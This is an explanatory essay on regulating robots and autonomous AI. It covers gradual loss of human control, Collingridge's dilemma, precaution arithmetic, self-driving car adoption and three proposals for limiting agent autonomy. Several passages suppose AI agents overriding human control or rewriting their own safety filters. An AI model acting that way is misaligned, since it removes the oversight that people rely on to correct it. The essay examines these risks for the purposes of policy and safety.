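In 2026, California stopped Waymo's cars from using its freeways with a single order. That was easy because humans still did almost all the driving. Suppose a state had 100,000 lorries, robots drove 90,000 of them, and a dangerous fault appeared in all the robots. The state would need 90,000 human drivers to replace them. If its driving schools could train 3,000 a month, that would take two and a half years, and without the lorries, shops would be short of food within days. The government could still order the lorries off the road, but it would probably let them keep running.

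People may lose skills before the machines that would replace them arrive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. For example, a young person who thinks lorry-driving jobs will soon vanish won't train for one, and the resulting shortage of drivers gives companies another reason to buy robots.

The owners of the machines can also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, so laws against the change may become harder to pass as it continues. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. On this account, no single machine is responsible, so much of the protection has to come from how society uses AI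 and supports the people it displaces.

Competition between countries may also make a government afraid to slow down alone, even if it is worried about the machines. If two countries each start with a million robots, and one doubles its number every year while the other doubles every two years, the first will have 32 times as many after ten years.

Still, people have moved away from entrenched technologies before. After a 1987 treaty, industry replaced most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though fridges and spray cans worldwide contained them. That was easier because companies could sell substitutes and no government relied on the old chemicals to stay in power.

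A crisis may also come before the change is complete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is doubtful. Mass unemployment could cause strikes, riots or a collapse in demand while companies still depend on human workers and customers, and any of these could halt the investment that robots need. But a government might respond to a strike by buying more robots.

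Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Irreversibility is the least tested part of their argument. Bainbridge's plant operators are small-scale evidence that people can lose skills they later need, but the operators could regain theirs with practice. A whole society would find that harder, but nobody knows how much harder, because no society has yet handed over enough of its work to find out.

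## The case for acting before serious harm occurs

If a society has to hand its work over to machines to learn whether it could take the work back, it may learn too late. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this kind of problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

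*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could have changed its design and use easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are easy to see, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things.

Home robots are still at the stage when safety features are cheap to add. A maker with a few hundred prototypes pays only for the part when it adds a stop button that works without a network. If it waits until it has sold a million robots, and a retrofit costs $100 each, adding the button will cost $100 million, and some owners won't have it fitted.

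### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects would fail. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling add that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones. A city could follow this advice by licensing several robotaxi companies with different software, so that one faulty update can't stop every taxi. A warehouse could keep its aisles wide enough for people to work in if it had to remove the robots.

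All of this costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, estimating the cost of monitoring air pollution was as impossible as foreseeing the pollution. He also points out that someone who knows nothing about the future has no reason to prefer the flexible option, since the mistakes it guards against may be trivial.

Croy responds that people are rarely so ignorant of a new technology's effects. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car. He therefore recommends, more modestly, that some of the options under development be easy to correct.

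Robots are mostly like the electric car, in that people already have experience with them. Investigators have studied factory deaths involving robots since 1979, and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. Collingridge's original argument applies better to things that have never happened, such as robots doing most of a country's transport work or building more robots without human involvement.

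### When a harm can't be undone

The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to act early. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) compares precaution to buying an option. When regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

A simple choice shows how much this can matter. Suppose a precaution costs 1 now and prevents a certain harm completely. Without it, the harm happens with probability p. It then costs 1 to repair what can be repaired, and leaves damage worth 50 that nobody can repair. The expected cost of waiting is:

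p × (1 + 50) = 51p

Acting early is cheaper when 51p is greater than 1, which means when p is above about 2%. If people could repair everything for 1, waiting would cost only p, which is never more than 1, so acting early would never be cheaper. Nearly all of the case for acting early therefore comes from the additional cost of 50.

The threshold rises if the precaution works badly. If it prevents the harm only half the time, p has to be above about 4%. It also rises if the precaution delays something useful. Call the value of the lost benefits B. Acting early is then cheaper when:

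51p > 1 + B

| Benefits lost through delay (B) | Acting early is cheaper when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 50 | 100%, so never |

Two people can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about the precaution because they value the benefits differently. Nobody knows the probability, p, of a harm like loss of control, but to make a decision, people only need to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. That is much easier when little would be lost through delay, because the threshold is then low, and few people would confidently put the chance of a serious but poorly understood harm below 2%.

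The lost benefits can be irreversible too. If a robot would have prevented deaths, the deaths caused by delaying it belong in B. Sunstein likewise points out that regulation in general can cause irreversible harm.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

The example so far treats precaution as a single decision, but in practice people can start small and learn as they go. Economists disagree about how far that favours caution.

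*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can switch to a powerful new technology, industry by industry. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman found that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. Without regulation, companies may adopt it too fast, since they bear only part of the damage.

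In this model, information about the harm arrives over time, regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead considered harms that come to light only through use. Nobody learns about such a harm by waiting, so faster adoption can be better.

For example, suppose a type of robot brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does damage of 5 in each year of use. If nobody could learn anything from the first year, using it would break even on average. Now suppose a year of full use always reveals whether the robot is dangerous.

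- **If owners can withdraw the robots,** they gain 2 when the robots are safe, and lose 4 and stop when they are dangerous. The average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4, a gain of 0.8.
- **If owners can't withdraw them,** the loss doubles to 8 and the average falls back to zero.
- **If owners can't withdraw them but start with half the robots,** the average is a gain of 0.2. This assumes that half as many robots have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and that owners deploy the rest if nothing goes wrong.

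So starting with a few robots can be worthwhile even if they can't be withdrawn later, and being able to withdraw them is much more valuable.

Robots partly fit both models. Researchers found, without endangering anyone, that moving a camera can ruin a learned policy, because they tested in simulation and in laboratories. But only the San Francisco power cut showed how quickly requests for help could overwhelm Waymo's staff. Regulators can sensibly require laboratory tests before allowing limited use, provided someone collects the results of that use and can order the robots to stop.

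### What waiting can cost

The best-known argument against too much caution concerns self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used to compare introducing the cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

In the first of two scenarios, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the second scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

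Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast self-driving cars improve, how fast they spread and how much people drive. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. Human drivers kill so many people, more than 37,000 in the United States in 2016, that even a small improvement saves many lives over decades. The cars also improve by driving, so banning them until they are safer slows their improvement.

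Waymo's record supports this argument. Its cars had faults that led to recalls, so a regulator who insisted on perfection would have kept them off the road. If the company's estimate is right, that would have led to roughly 840 more crashes with injuries by the middle of 2026.

The numbers are less solid than the argument. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020. It's also hard to tell when a car has become 10% safer, because showing that its death rate is 10% lower than a human driver's would take more than 20 billion miles of driving, although comparing injury rates would take fewer. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was running a robotics start-up that worked on autonomous vehicles, and states that this had no influence on the research.

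Kalra thinks the right time to release the cars is probably some time after they beat the average driver but before they are nearly perfect. She warns that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all. China's freeze on new robotaxi licences after the stoppage in Wuhan was a small-scale example of such a backlash.

The philosopher Max More turned this way of thinking into a general rule. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. More argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms, and choose measures in proportion to how likely and how large the effects are. He also wants people to treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, according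 to excerpts in a blog post on the principle.

It is right to count lost opportunities, as B does in the worked example. Treating risks equally also corrects a bias, since people tolerate deaths caused by human drivers that they would not tolerate from machines. But always putting proven threats first means acting too late on the harms that worried Collingridge, which become certain only when it is too late to change the technology.

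Early rules can also lock in the wrong design. If regulators had required robotaxis to get a person's approval at every dark traffic light, the queue for remote assistants in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 would have been even longer, though the rule would have seemed careful beforehand. A rule that a robot must stop when it loses its connection would have left a hundred cars standing in traffic in Wuhan. Such rules also become hard to change once companies have built their products around them and inspectors have learned to check compliance. Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying the result they want, such as a car that never blocks an ambulance, and by setting a date to review the rule.

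The argument from self-driving cars doesn't apply equally to all robots, because it depends on the deaths that the machine prevents. A robot that folds laundry may save its owner several hours a week, but it prevents few deaths. If its release is a year late, the loss is mostly convenience, so B is fairly small and even a modest risk to children can justify the delay. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed is more like the car, because going without help is dangerous too.

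### Three proposals and one home robot

A wheeled home robot with two arms might tidy the kitchen using a learned policy to move its arms and a general AI model to choose the next chore. Three proposals for limiting autonomy would treat this robot quite differently.

Rovatsos (2022), in *Incremental Autonomy*, wants developers to build complex systems out of existing parts and raise their autonomy in steps, checking at each one that people can still control the result. He thinks users need to be able to direct the machine's behaviour, but don't need to understand how it works inside.

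The maker might begin with a robot that stays at the counter and loads the dishwasher while someone watches. After tests, the robot could work there alone, and later drive around the room. Each combination of skills needs its own tests. Rovatsos gives the example of a legged robot that walks safely and then gets arms. When it carries something delicate, it may have to walk more slowly and keep further from obstacles, although neither the legs nor the arms have changed.

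Problems can also arise between separate devices. In another of his examples, a care home links a system that monitors rooms to a phone assistant that controls equipment. The assistant misinterprets a command and a device malfunctions. The resident tries to correct it, and the monitoring system mistakes the resident's movements for an emergency.

This approach suits robots well, since it produces evidence before each increase in risk. But it takes a lot of work, because ten skills can form 45 pairs and the maker has to repeat earlier tests whenever it retrains the policy. Rovatsos also sets no pass mark, so a company in a hurry could move through the steps quickly and still claim to have followed his method.

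Feng and colleagues propose that the developer give a working agent to a third party, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case". This is a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will not exceed a stated level of autonomy. The third party runs its own private tests and, if the agent passes, issues a certificate that covers only one set of tools and one environment. If either changes, the developer has to renew the certificate, though a minor change could get a faster review.

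The kitchen robot might get a certificate for the level where its user is an approver. It could wipe the table alone but would have to ask before turning on the stove. If the maker added a knife holder or sold the robot for use in nurseries, the robot would need a new certificate. The maker could no longer decide by itself that its tests were good enough.

Feng and colleagues wrote their proposal for software agents, and it would need changes for robots. Two computers with the same operating system are much more alike than two kitchens, so the certificate would have to describe a range of homes. Limiting a robot's autonomy also doesn't limit how dangerous it is. A robot that asks before using the stove can still crush a finger in a drawer between requests. Owners who approve thirty requests a day will probably stop reading them, a problem Feng and colleagues raise.

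Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go furthest, arguing in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build agents that can write and run new code beyond the limits their developers set, because such agents could override human control. These agents are the highest of five levels, which the paper ranks by how much control the AI model has over how a program runs. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At the next three, it chooses between fixed paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop.

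They reached this view by examining how more autonomy affects each of 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but it increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit in the final step to full autonomy. Others have argued that fully autonomous systems could make up for human errors or help researchers understand intelligence. Feng and colleagues add that a person's intervention can make the result worse if the task is too complex for the person to follow.

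Under the ban, the kitchen robot's AI model could choose chores and use skills that the maker has tested. If it encountered a new type of dishwasher, it couldn't write itself a new control program and run it outside those limits. This rule is clear, and it would stop a robot from rewriting its own safety filter.

A ban based on whether a model writes and runs its own code would miss much of the danger, which comes from how the robot moves. A learned policy can swing a pan into someone's face without writing any code, while a general model that writes a program in a simulator, where it can't move anything, may be harmless. The ban would also cover some useful work. In Project Fetch, Claude wrote and ran programs for a robot dog, though a researcher approved its commands. Mitchell and colleagues, who want people to keep some control, might accept that work with the researcher's approval, but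 the ban would probably cover it otherwise.

Supporters of human judgement cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared different warning systems and found that the report was wrong. The example shows the value of independent information as much as that of human judgement. The Patriot missile crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 lacked such information.

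A maker could combine the proposals by raising the robot's autonomy in steps, getting an outside certificate for the larger steps, and never letting the AI model change the safety filter or the stop button. That last restriction would make the robot very little less useful, because it can tidy a kitchen without changing either. A complete ban on robots that write code would sacrifice more usefulness, and a similar ban for software agents would come rather late, since people already leave coding agents to work alone for long periods.

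### What the law requires before and after harm

Some laws already require makers to act before anyone is hurt, while others apply after someone has been hurt. In the European Union, the main rules for autonomous machines take effect over about two years.

| Rules | Before harm | After a fault or injury |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Makers assess risks and show that the machine meets safety requirements | Makers correct, withdraw or recall dangerous machines |
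| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible | Providers report serious incidents |
| EU product liability rules, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | No direct duty | Makers compensate people whom a defective product injures |
| US federal vehicle safety rules, already in force | Makers certify that their own cars meet the standards | Companies report crashes and recall defective cars |

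The Machinery Regulation comes closest to Collingridge's advice. It requires control systems whose behaviour develops through machine learning to keep the machine within its defined task and space, record data about safety decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at all times. If such a system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it before sale. It is less clear how these rules apply to a policy that learns only at the factory and then stays the same until the next update.

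The regulation may not apply to the kitchen robot, because it leaves out household appliances that EU rules for electrical or radio equipment already cover. The maker would first have to work out whether a robot with two arms is a household appliance. General product safety law would still require the robot to be safe, but its requirements are much less detailed.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay gives companies and standards bodies time to prepare, and may prevent some badly designed rules. But more products will be in use before the duties apply, which makes later changes more expensive.

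The US federal government doesn't approve cars, including self-driving ones, before their makers sell them. The House of Representatives passed a bill for a national framework in 2017, but it never became law. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It can also demand a recall, which sometimes comes before anyone is hurt, as with the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. States can be stricter. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars.

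China is introducing registration for humanoid robots. A register can help officials find every robot of a faulty model and identify who is responsible for each, though it doesn't test whether a robot is safe.

Liability law works mainly after an injury, but it can change what makers do beforehand. Under the new EU rules, software counts as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court can presume this if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Suppose a company has 100,000 robots in use, one in 10,000 seriously injures someone each year, and each injury costs €200,000 in compensation. The company can expect to pay €2 million a year, or €20 per robot, so a safeguard that prevents these injuries for €10 per robot a year would save it money.

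The threat of liability can also deter useful inventions. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability. That may not be bad if the missing implants would have been dangerous, but we can't tell from patent counts which ones would have been.

Liability deters a company much less if the damage could exceed everything it owns, because a bankrupt company can't pay. If people gradually lose control through thousands of separate decisions to buy robots, there may be no defective product and nobody to sue.
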